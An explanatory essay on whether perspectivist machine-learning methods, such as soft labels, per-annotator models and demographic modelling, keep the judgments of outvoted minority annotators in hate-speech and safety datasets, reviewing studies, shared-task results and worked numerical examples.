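# Do perspectivist methods answer the charge that majority labels erase minority values?

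## The charge against majority labels and the perspectivist reply

Many AI systems learn to make judgments by copying those of people. To build a hate speech filter, for example, a developer collects many posts and recruits people, called annotators, to give each post a label from a fixed set, such as "hateful", "offensive" and "normal". Several annotators usually label the same post, and they often disagree about offence or harm. The developer then reduces their labels to one, usually the majority label, which is the one most of them chose. The developer trains the system on these final labels and later grades it by how often its answers match them.

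Critics argue that majority labels erase minority values, because a group outnumbered among the annotators can lose every vote on which it differs from the rest. Perspectivism, a reply from within machine learning, keeps the differing labels and models them as information instead of reducing them to one correct answer.

### From many labels to one

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), trace the habit of removing disagreement to an ideal of truth in which good data are data people agree on, and a label that departs from the majority must be a mistake. To remove disagreement, developers can train annotators until they agree, or have them discuss a case until they reach a common answer. The most common method is to count votes, which is faster and cheaper.

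The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) lists 48 hate speech datasets that labeled posts by simple majority, 27 that brought in annotators from outside the original pool, eight that settled disagreements in meetings, and nine that discarded posts that annotators disagreed on. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (May 2026), a review of two decades of work on Arabic, still describes evaluation against single reference labels as the norm.

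A single label per example is sometimes appropriate. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which ask annotators to apply the developer's rule, from descriptive ones, which ask for their own opinions. If the rule is clear, a dissenting label may simply be an error, and a vote is a reasonable way to remove it. The charge applies when the developer asked for opinions and then treated the outvoted ones as errors. The two kinds of guideline are not fully separate, though. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that clarifying an ambiguous safety rule often requires a value choice.

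Chatbot training involves a similar reduction. To collect preference data, developers have annotators read a prompt and two or more responses and record which response is better. A reward model learns from these records to score responses, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores. Each response has one score for everybody. If the developer first takes a majority vote, a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split produce the same training label.

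Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two such datasets, whose creators had published only aggregated labels. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The reward models scored one response above the other by about as much on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Most of the disagreement came from things like length, format or an unclear prompt, so much of what the majority vote removes here is taste rather than moral conviction. But annotators also disagreed over whether and how a chatbot should refuse a request, where the stakes are closer to those of hate speech.

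### One comment, ten annotators

Suppose that ten annotators judge whether a comment is harmful. Seven belong to group A and three to group B.

| | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 6 |
| Group B | 3 | 0 |
| All ten | 4 | 6 |

Four annotators chose "harmful" and six chose "not harmful", so the majority label is "not harmful". That label matches the judgment of six of the seven annotators in group A but omits the unanimous view of group B. A developer could instead train the system on a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. Here the soft label for "harmful" is 0.4. It records how much dissent there was but not who dissented, so it would also be 0.4 if all four objectors had been in group A.

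Group B's judgment can be lost at three places: in the record, in the model's predictions and in the final decision.

The record is whatever the developer stores and publishes. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail. Some datasets contain only the aggregated label, and some contain the distribution of labels, which for this comment means the figure 0.4. Others list each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, and a few add sociodemographic attributes such as age, gender, race and education. With anonymous identifiers, a researcher could notice that the same three people keep dissenting together, but would need the attributes to see that they are group B. More than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* (78) report no annotator demographics, and *Are we chasing ghosts?*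 (2026), which measures polarization between annotator groups, lists the shortage of suitable data as a limitation of its analysis.

Minority judgments can also be missing from the data altogether. Most projects ask far fewer than ten people about each example, and *NUTMEG* (2025), which presents a method for separating real disagreement from careless labelling, notes that some examples reach no minority annotator when a project assigns a few annotators at random. Of the possible draws of three from the ten people above, 29% contain nobody from group B and a third produce a majority for "harmful", so the label depends partly on who is asked.

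A full record of annotators' labels does not guarantee that a model will learn the minority's judgments. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a standard language model on the majority labels from HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts with three annotators each. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On the divided test posts, the model's answer matched a minority annotator's only 29% of the time. When it erred on posts that had divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was still 0.71, so its output would give a moderator little warning that the case was disputed.

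Some of those minority labels may be mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues checked this by comparing the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for their labels. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed on such a post, the two annotators had highlighted substantially overlapping words. This overlap fits a disagreement about where hatred begins better than it fits careless reading, but three annotators per post are too few to tell which explanation is right for any single post. HateXplain also doesn't record annotator attributes, so the result is about outvoted individuals, not groups. One proposed remedy is the annotator model, which predicts how a particular annotator would label a new example.

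A minority judgment can also be lost at the decision itself. A platform has to leave the comment up or take it down, and Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that systems typically produce one output even when they model many opinions. Suppose a model predicts all ten annotators perfectly. If the platform then counts the predicted votes, the result is 4 to 6 again. What happens to group B now depends on the aggregation rule, which turns many judgments into one result. Majority vote is one such rule; others are a weighted average and a rule that protects the worst-off group. In jury learning, the developer instead chooses which kinds of annotator sit on the jury, and the jury's predicted votes decide the case. The later sections test whether a minority judgment survives at each of the three places.

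### Whose judgments the majority label matches

The charge holds that majority voting goes against some groups more than others, so scattered dissent is not enough to support it. An early finding by Prabhakaran and colleagues prompted much of the later work. They measured how well each annotator's labels agreed with the majority labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was very uneven across eight labelling tasks. When judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3.

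One dataset of texts labeled for positive or negative sentiment also included demographic information about its 1,481 annotators. White annotators' average agreement with the majority label was 0.42 and Black annotators' was 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

The racial gap is real but small, about a fifth of the standard deviation within either group, so many White annotators agreed less with the majority label than the average Black annotator did. The task was also mild, since nobody had to judge harm. Prabhakaran and colleagues had to drop every group with fewer than 50 annotators, which excluded two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator, among others. The evidence that made the charge famous therefore leaves out the smallest minorities, for whom the charge matters most.

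In the closest recent counterpart, Oesterling and colleagues used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that people of varied backgrounds had rated as safe or unsafe. They fitted simple rules that reproduced each demographic group's majority labels, then compared these with rules fitted to the overall majority labels. Most groups had distinct rules that identified conversations the group rated unsafe but the overall majority rated safe. A system trained on the overall majority labels would not learn that those groups considered these conversations unsafe.

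The groups whose disagreements such rules captured least were Generation Z, people with a college degree, women and White people, each the largest group in its category. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of the literature on data annotation, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination and holds that it typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. The findings on gender do not fit that description. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant gender difference, and in DICES the larger group was women. It is safer to say that, where groups differ, majority voting favours the group with the most annotators. On the crowdsourcing platforms that supply many annotators, that group is often White people. Fleisig and colleagues cite survey evidence that American workers on Mechanical Turk, one such platform, are disproportionately White and young.

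Two features of the DICES analysis limit what it can prove. The rules could only mark a conversation as unsafe, so the method could not detect cases in which a group finds acceptable what the majority condemns. Each group's position was also decided by majority vote, which left out dissenters within the group. Oesterling and colleagues also found that some annotators had misunderstood the task and rated the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's last reply, so not every judgment that a vote discards expresses a value.

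*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) also reports group differences for generated images. Latino annotators, for instance, disagreed more about explicit content. Some evidence points the other way for labels that language models produce in place of people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four datasets and found that the best predictor of agreement between models and humans was how much the humans disagreed among themselves, not their demographics.

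### Perspectivism, weak and strong

*It's the end of the gold standard as we know it* (2020) was an early call for researchers to stop relying on majority labels as the fixed reference for irony, abuse and other highly subjective matters. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a general programme. The 2023 version by Cabitza and colleagues gives the standard definition, in which perspectivism opposes removing disagreement and proposes methods that "preserve divergence of opinions and integrate multiple perspectives" when developers build the reference data and train models on it. Perspectivism applies to more than politics and offence, and Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases.

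The Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online call, asked researchers not to publish datasets with aggregated labels alone, to promote perspectivist methods among colleagues and in papers, and to send in literature and datasets that keep annotators' separate labels. This summary follows *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (2024) by Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, who circulated the manifesto.

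Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism from strong. Under the weak form, developers collect many labels from many people but still reduce them to one. Asking ten annotators instead of two makes it more likely that someone from group B takes part, but a simple vote among the ten still returns "not harmful". Refinements of the vote may not help. One method in the 2021 paper discards any example without a statistically significant majority, which would include a comment with a 4–6 split. Another gives more weight to reliable annotators. Cabitza and colleagues allow developers to estimate reliability by agreement with everybody else, in which case group B's members will count for even less if the group is regularly outvoted.

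Strong perspectivism keeps the separate labels through training or evaluation. It also aims to do more for minorities. Cabitza and colleagues want to avoid ratifying the majority's opinion as if it were objective, and to give a voice to the few who disagree. How much of group B's view is preserved still depends on the technique. The 2021 paper classifies training on soft labels as strong, although a soft label of 0.4 does not show who objected. It also classifies as strong the models that learn each annotator's labels separately, which could in principle reproduce all three objections. Neither weak nor strong perspectivism includes a rule for the final decision, and Cabitza and colleagues say that, for now, they will not dispute the assumption that a system should output a single best label.

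Critics have three main objections to the perspectivist reply. The first is that modelling demographic groups is essentialist, in that it treats people as sharing a fixed outlook because they belong to the same group. The second is that developers choose which groups count, since they decide which attributes to record and how much weight to give each group. The third is that perspectivism postpones the political decision about aggregation instead of settling it democratically.

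## How separate labels are modelled, and how well dissenters are predicted

A developer who has stored every annotator's label can train a model on soft labels or build a multi-annotator model, which predicts each annotator's label separately. The two methods differ in how much of group B's judgment they preserve.

### Training on the share of votes

A classifier reads a text and outputs a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is a number that grows as the probabilities move away from the target. The standard loss is cross-entropy. If p_c is the share of annotators who chose answer c, and q_c is the model's probability for c, then the loss on one example is

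H(p, q) = −Σ p_c ln q_c

where the sum runs over the possible answers. For the comment that four of the ten annotators called harmful, this becomes

L(q) = −0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q)

where q is the model's probability for "harmful". The slope of this curve is −0.4/q + 0.6/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.4, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the vote share. With the majority label as the target, the loss is −ln(1 − q), which keeps falling until q reaches 0.

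| Model's probability for "harmful" | Loss with the soft label (0.4) | Loss with the majority label ("not harmful") |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.20 |

A model that is 95% sure the comment is harmless does almost perfectly by the majority label and badly by the soft label.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained the same kind of model on both targets, using datasets about logical inference, politeness and ambiguous images. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' votes, reducing the KL divergence (the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum) by 13% for inference, 16% for politeness and 32% for images. The researchers report 32% as an average, but their own results show that it is the figure for images alone. Accuracy at predicting the majority's answer rose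 from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference data and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. Keeping the dissent therefore did not significantly reduce accuracy, at least on these tasks, none of which is about harm.

Soft labels omit who dissented, and training on them does not restore that information. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the soft-label loss equals the average loss from training on one annotator's vote drawn at random. In our example, four draws in ten produce "harmful", whoever cast those votes. Training on the votes one by one therefore does not help group B unless the model also receives information about who cast each vote.

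Small panels add a second problem, because with three annotators the soft label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If three of the ten annotators were drawn at random, there would be a one in six chance of including none of the four objectors. The soft label would then be 0, and the model would be trained to predict that nobody objects to the comment.

### Predicting each annotator

The standard multi-annotator design comes from Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*. It works as follows:

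1. A language model called BERT turns the post into a list of 768 numbers. This encoder is common to all annotators.
2. Each annotator has a separate output layer, which converts those numbers into a probability that this annotator would call the post hateful.
3. The loss adds up the cross-entropy for every annotator who labeled the post. Annotators who never saw it contribute nothing.
4. Training adjusts each output layer using its own annotator's labels, and adjusts the encoder using everybody's.

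For our comment, group B's three output layers could each give "harmful" a high probability while six of group A's seven give it a low one. The model's predictions would then differ from those it would make if all four objectors were in group A. The model can also fill in missing votes. If the project had shown the comment only to group A, the model could still estimate group B's reactions from the labels they gave to other comments.

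Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the design on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 social media posts, each labeled by about three of 18 annotators. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that were flagged. An ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 57.3 at predicting the majority label. The multi-annotator model, after a majority vote among its 18 outputs, scored 59.5. It took about 22 minutes to train, compared with 20.5 for the ordinary model.

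They also trained 18 separate models, one per annotator. The models share nothing, so no annotator's labels can dilute another's. But this approach scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labeled too few posts to train a model alone, so some sharing seems necessary in practice.

Even with a shared encoder, having too few labels from some annotators can be a problem. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts that 82 annotators labeled for emotions, the multi-annotator model beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Six annotators had contributed fewer than 100 labels each, and some output layers had no positive examples to learn from. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-annotator model did better on four of the six emotions, though the two models' ranges of scores still largely overlapped. But excluding people because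 they contributed few labels sits awkwardly with the method's aim of protecting minorities.

Later designs mostly change how a model shares information across annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works and describes a move from separate output layers to annotator embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes an annotator's labelling habits. The model combines it with the numbers for the text and passes both through one common output function, so it can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each. Some versions add sociodemographic attributes to the embedding, and others predict individual labels and the overall vote distribution together. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and trains on the groups, which worked better than either majority labels or one model per annotator. That should suit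 a dissenter whose views are shared by others in the dataset, but someone who agrees with nobody may be grouped with people whose views differ.

Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful methods use partial pooling, in which the predictions for each annotator depend partly on that annotator's own labels and partly on everyone else's. This finding does not establish whether partial pooling works as well for dissenters as for other annotators.

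### Who the models predict badly

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, provide the broadest test so far. They assembled 46 English datasets of ratings on matters such as hate speech, politeness, humour and emotion. They then ran 15 algorithms from six families:

- multi-annotator models of the kind just described, with five different encoders
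- MASDA, which gives each annotator a small network of their own between a shared encoder and a shared output stage
- kernel matrix factorization, a technique from recommender systems
- neural collaborative filtering, also from recommender systems
- TabFM, a general model for filling in tables
- simple averages, as a baseline

None of the algorithms used demographic information. The researchers held back about 5% of the ratings in each dataset, trained the algorithms on the rest, and compared their predictions with the held-back ratings.

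To identify the dissenters, they gave every annotator a disagreement score. This is the proportion of a text's other annotators who rated it differently, averaged over all the texts that the annotator shared with somebody else. On our comment, each member of group B, like the lone objector in group A, disagrees with six of the other nine annotators, which gives 0.67. The remaining six members of group A disagree with four of nine, or 0.44.

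The researchers then fitted a regression:

error = α + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × test count + residual

Error is the average squared error for one annotator, divided by the square of the rating range to make scales of different lengths comparable. α takes a separate value for each pairing of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares annotators within the same dataset under the same algorithm. Sparsity is the proportion of texts that the annotator did not rate, and test count adjusts for how many of the annotator's ratings were held out for testing. Disagreement and sparsity are measured in standard deviations.

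Squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.033. When labels and predictions are both yes or no, squared error is the share of wrong predictions. An increase of 0.025 then means 2.5 more mistakes per hundred labels, or about five more for someone whose disagreement is two standard deviations above the mean. This modest increase remained when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms and when they resampled the datasets 10,000 times.

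The number of ratings an annotator had given made no significant difference (estimate 0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003). Lowmanstone and colleagues had expected people with fewer ratings to fare worse, as the GoEmotions results would suggest. The two findings may be compatible, because the regression gives more weight to annotators with more ratings in the test set, and somebody who gave 20 ratings would have only about one there. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who gave very few labels. For everyone else, it suggests that collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to close the gap.

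### Why dissenters might be harder to predict

Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test the cause. One plausible candidate is the pooling itself. In a simple version of partial pooling, the model predicts how often an annotator will object to a certain kind of joke as

(n × own rate + k × overall rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of such jokes the annotator has labeled and k sets the strength of the pooling. Suppose that all annotators together object to 40% of these jokes, and let n and k both be 10. For an annotator who objects to 45%, the prediction is 42.5%, which is nearly right. For a member of group B who objects to 90%, it is 65%, which is 25 points too low. Pooling helps when an annotator's own labels are few and erratic, but it moves every prediction towards the average, and dissenters are the furthest from it.

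Something similar can happen in a neural network's shared encoder, even though the network doesn't apply this formula. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the total loss over all annotators. A feature of the text that matters only to group B, such as a slur that group A does not recognize, reduces the loss on only a few labels. The encoder may therefore represent that feature poorly, and a separate output layer cannot respond to a distinction that the encoder has dropped.

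One of the 15 algorithms could be used to check this explanation, because it involves no pooling. It predicts each annotator's own average rating and uses nobody else's ratings. If its predictions for dissenters were just as poor, pooling could not be the main cause. However, the published regression does not include separate results for this algorithm.

There are at least two other explanations, the first of which is noise. An annotator who clicks at random will often disagree with other people, and no model can predict those answers. Such a person would have a high disagreement score and a high prediction error without holding any minority view. Xu and Jurgens cite research across four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, so carelessness and changes of mind could account for a good part of the effect.

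The other explanation is that, in many of these datasets, different annotators rated different texts. An annotator who happened to receive many ambiguous texts would disagree with others more often and also be harder to predict. The regression adjusts for the dataset but not for the difficulty of the texts each annotator saw.

Researchers can distinguish careless labels from considered ones by asking annotators the same question twice. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) did this in *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether comments were sexist. On 96 repeated comments, annotators gave the same answer 93.4% of the time on average, and every annotator was at least 95% accurate on clear cases inserted as a check. Yet one Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled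 55%. Inattention is unlikely to explain this gap, which looks more like a disagreement about what counts as sexist. Repeating Lowmanstone and colleagues' regression on data with these checks would show whether models also predict consistent dissenters badly.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models might concentrate on guidelines that make annotators agree more. This is sensible if the disagreement is mostly confusion, but if annotators disagree because their values differ, the guidelines would improve the model's score by removing minority judgments from the data before training begins.

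### Scores that hide the failure

Whether researchers notice a problem with dissenters also depends on how they score their models. For example, three models might predict the labels of our ten annotators. The first predicts all ten correctly. The second predicts "not harmful" for everyone. The third predicts four objections, all from members of group A, including the one who really objected.

| | Matches majority label | Error in the share of objectors | Wrong labels, all ten annotators | Wrong labels, group B |
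|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | Yes | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| "Not harmful" for everyone | Yes | 0.4 | 40% | 100% |
| Four objections, all from group A | Yes | 0 | 60% | 100% |

The three models score equally well against the majority label. Comparing vote shares reveals the second model's errors but not the third's. Checking individual labels reveals both models' errors, but an average over all annotators can still hide how badly a model predicts a minority. Suppose group B disagrees with a unanimous group A on only one comment in ten. A model that always gives group B the same answer as group A would be right about 97% of all labels, but wrong about group B whenever the groups disagreed.

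The results from the Gab Hate Corpus have this weakness. The improvement from 57.3 to 59.5 is in predicting the majority label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also scored the 18 outputs against the annotators' own labels and obtained an F1 of 63.2, but they pooled all the annotators, so this score does not separately measure how well the model predicted labels that the majority had outvoted.

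Muhumuza and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They also trained a HateXplain model on soft labels and another with 106 separate annotator outputs. On divided posts, the majority-label model's answers matched a minority annotator 29% of the time, and either method raised this to only 31%. The model with separate outputs did have lower average confidence when it confused "hateful" with "offensive" (0.50 instead of 0.71).

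That result is disappointing for perspectivism, but it is not a clean test of the separate outputs, because Muhumuza and colleagues averaged all 106 into a single answer before scoring. They acknowledge that averaging can hide minority predictions that individual outputs had learned. They also report that accuracy on divided posts fell from 57.9% to 54.5% with separate outputs. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority, so a fall is not necessarily a failure for a model designed to represent other people too.

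Bazaid and Zubiaga's comparison shows that the choice of score can affect how much modelling disagreement appears to help. They trained two Arabic language models in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output per annotator. The average F1 scores against majority labels were nearly the same, at 0.765, 0.774 and 0.774. There was a clearer, though still small, improvement in predicting the share of annotators who would call a comment sexist, where the average error fell from about 25 percentage points with majority labels to 23 with soft labels and 22 with separate outputs. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but made them worse on unanimous ones, and neither soft labels nor separate outputs enabled the models to tell reliably which comments were contested.

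### The LeWiDi 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition of Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a shared task, or competition in which teams build systems for the same datasets and the organizers score them in the same way. This edition dropped majority labels from the scoring altogether. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and the datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference.

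In Task A, teams predicted the distribution of labels for each text. For irony and inference, the organizers used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If the actual shares are 0.4 and 0.6 and a system predicts 0 and 1, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. For sarcasm and paraphrase, where annotators had used numerical scales, the organizers used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 5 when an annotator said 6 gives a smaller distance than predicting 1.

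In Task B, teams predicted the label of each named annotator. The score was the share of wrong labels or, for ratings on a scale, the average distance from the true rating. As a baseline, the organizers predicted the most common answer every time.

The irony data are the most relevant here, because they involve a subjective judgment and a large pool of 506 annotators.

| Irony dataset | Best system | Most-common-answer baseline |
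|---|---|---|
| Task A: average error in the share who saw irony | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Task B: wrong individual labels | 28.9% | 31.6% |

(With two possible answers, the error in the share is half the Manhattan distance.) Opt-ICL won both tasks and was the only system to beat the baseline significantly on Task B. Even so, it got more than a quarter of individual labels wrong and beat a method that ignores both the text and the annotator by less than three percentage points. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect the large number of annotators made the task hard.

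Systems did much better on the two small datasets, where the same four people had labeled almost everything. On the inference task, the best system had an error of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. These datasets also contained the annotators' written explanations for their labels, and the leading systems used them. Four well-documented annotators are much easier to predict than hundreds of crowdworkers who each label a few posts, as is often the case in content moderation datasets.

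The competition did produce one result that is encouraging for modelling individuals, because the top three systems all predicted individual annotators' labels first and then combined them into a distribution. Knowing who tends to object seems to help in estimating how many people will. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, which gave a large language model examples of an annotator's past labels and asked how that person would label a new text.

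The competition's overall results do not separate dissenters from everyone else, so a system could rank highly even if it poorly predicted the labels of the people who disagree most. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system can represent people whose labels it has never seen. Most people affected by a moderation system are in that group.

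### How much loss the methods prevent

Neither method can recover records the developer has discarded. Soft-label training needs the vote counts, and a multi-annotator model needs each label linked to an annotator. If the developer keeps the linked labels, group B's judgments stay on record, and a multi-annotator model can use them to estimate how group B would have voted on comments its members never saw. Neither method helps people the developer never recruited, because they provided no labels.

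Perspectivist methods reduce the erasure of minority labels in prediction but do not end it. The measured gains are mostly small, and errors are larger for the annotators who disagree most. Some of that extra error probably comes from careless annotators, whose labels do not need to be preserved. To find out how much, researchers would have to ask annotators to label some texts twice, then report how often the model correctly predicts a consistent annotator's label when it differs from the majority's.

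## How much demographic categories explain

When a developer has no labels from a person, that person's age, gender or race may be the only clue to how they would judge a comment. Some annotator models therefore use these attributes, and jury learning uses them when it predicts each juror's vote. These methods work for people the developer never recruited only if a person's demographic group is a good predictor of their judgments.

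### The ecological fallacy

In the running example, a model that receives only the annotator's group would be most accurate if it predicted "not harmful" for all seven members of group A and "harmful" for all three members of group B. It would be correct for nine of the ten annotators.

Suppose most members of group A find a comment harmless, but one member sides with group B and finds it harmful. A developer who assumes that this person finds the comment harmless, because most of group A does, commits the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about an individual from the average of the individual's group. William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950. He showed that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. A developer can make this statistical mistake without holding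 any essentialist belief about the group.

How much damage the fallacy does depends on how informative the groups are. Suppose a model predicts the probability of a "harmful" label from each of the ten annotators. If it predicts the overall rate of 0.4 for everybody, its average squared error is 0.24. If it predicts each group's own rate, 1/7 for group A and 1 for group B, the error falls to 0.086. This 64% reduction is the share of the variance in the labels that the groups explain.

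Demographic groups usually explain little of the variation in annotators' labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful posts about American elections, reports associations between annotators' attributes and their labels as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For a yes-or-no label, the square of V is the share of variance explained. The largest value was 0.27, between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, so ideology explained about 7% of the variance in that label. Education and area of residence had significant associations between 0.07 and 0.15, which means each explained roughly 0.5% to 2%.

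*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in a set of sexism labels to differences between the tweets, which leaves 8% for the annotators' demographics and everything else. Gender and age made no significant difference to the labels, but ethnicity and region did.

### Adding groups to a model of individuals

A small share of variance might still improve a model's predictions. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, ran the first direct test. They used 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 American annotators had given to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, about 22 labels each, and compared three models:

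- **Individuals only.** This is the multi-annotator design described earlier.
- **Real groups.** Between the shared encoder and the annotators' separate output layers, the researchers inserted a layer for each demographic group. All women's predictions pass through one layer, for example, and all men's through another. They built separate versions for gender, age, education and sexual orientation.
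- **Shuffled groups.** This model has the same layers, but the researchers assigned annotators to the groups at random, keeping the groups' relative sizes.

They scored each model on individual labels with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "toxic" and "not toxic". These are some of the results for gender and age:

| Annotators | Individuals only | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
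| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

No difference between the models was statistically significant, for these groups or any others.

The row for the youngest annotators shows why the shuffled control matters. Real age groups raised their score by a point, but shuffled groups raised it by just as much, so the gain gives no reason to think that age helps to predict toxicity judgments. A group layer gives the model more parameters to adjust, which can improve its fit whatever the groups are.

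This experiment measures how much knowing a person's group improves a model's predictions once the model has that person's own labels. Those labels may already contain the information that group membership would have provided. If a woman has marked a dozen sexist jokes as toxic, knowing her gender hardly helps a model predict her reaction to the next one. The experiment therefore does not prove that the groups judge alike.

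The test also had limited power for small groups. Only 23 annotators were non-binary, and their scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of six to seven points, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of a few points. Orlikowski and colleagues add that they tested one attribute at a time, and that groups might matter more in data about content that attacks those groups.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion with data from the same toxicity dataset. They argue that separate output layers need more labels than most crowdworkers provide, and that single attributes are too coarse. Their model has one shared output stage and takes a combination of attributes, including education, ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality. Training moves two annotators' representations closer together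 when they give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree. The model scored an F1 of 0.645 on toxicity, against 0.543 for a model with separate outputs, and 0.725 against 0.608 on a hate speech dataset.

These gains shrank when Zhang and Çöltekin used a different text encoder, RoBERTa. With that encoder, a simple model trained on majority labels without any attributes scored 0.613 on toxicity and 0.702 on hate speech. Their own model scored 0.645 and 0.710, a lead of about three points on toxicity and one on hate speech.

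They also report no shuffled control. By their counts, about two thirds of the annotators in the toxicity test set, and nearly all of those in the hate speech test set, also had labels in the training data. A combination of eight attributes will often fit only one of these annotators, so the model could be using the attributes to identify individuals and learning their habits.

### Annotators the model has never seen

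Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations, and sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary annotator ID number, or both. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

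In one set of experiments, the model was tested on new texts labelled by annotators it had seen in training. Giving it the annotators' attributes improved its predictions slightly but consistently over the text alone. Giving it their ID numbers improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID made no substantial further difference. An ID number only lets the model connect a person's labels with one another, so the gain must come from how that person labelled other texts.

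In the other set, the annotators were new. Their ID numbers could not help the model because they were not in its training data. Their attributes could have helped if the model had learned how people with those attributes tend to judge, but the gain over the text alone was negligible. Developers face the same situation with people who never labeled anything, and group-based prediction would be most useful there.

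Orlikowski and colleagues compared people with common and unique combinations of attributes to find out why attributes had helped with familiar annotators. The offensiveness data include 17 White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Black man in his early thirties who had not finished high school. His four attributes identify him as well as an ID number would. The gains were largest for annotators with unique combinations, while those with the most common ones saw no consistent or substantial improvement, so the model had mostly used attributes to recognize individuals.

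Another possible explanation, which the researchers mention, is that people with rare combinations of attributes have had distinctive experiences that affect their judgments more strongly. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need to recruit several people with the same rare combination and check whether they give similar labels.

The datasets may also be too small to teach a model about groups. In the experiments with new annotators, only 86 people labelled the safety training data and 183 the offensiveness data, so many combinations of race, age, gender and education had one representative or none. The sentiment dataset had 1,036 training annotators and showed no real benefit either, which makes small numbers a less convincing explanation. Prompting a model to answer as a person with certain attributes, without training it on anyone's labels, mostly had no effect or made results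 slightly worse, apart from a gain of about three points on politeness.

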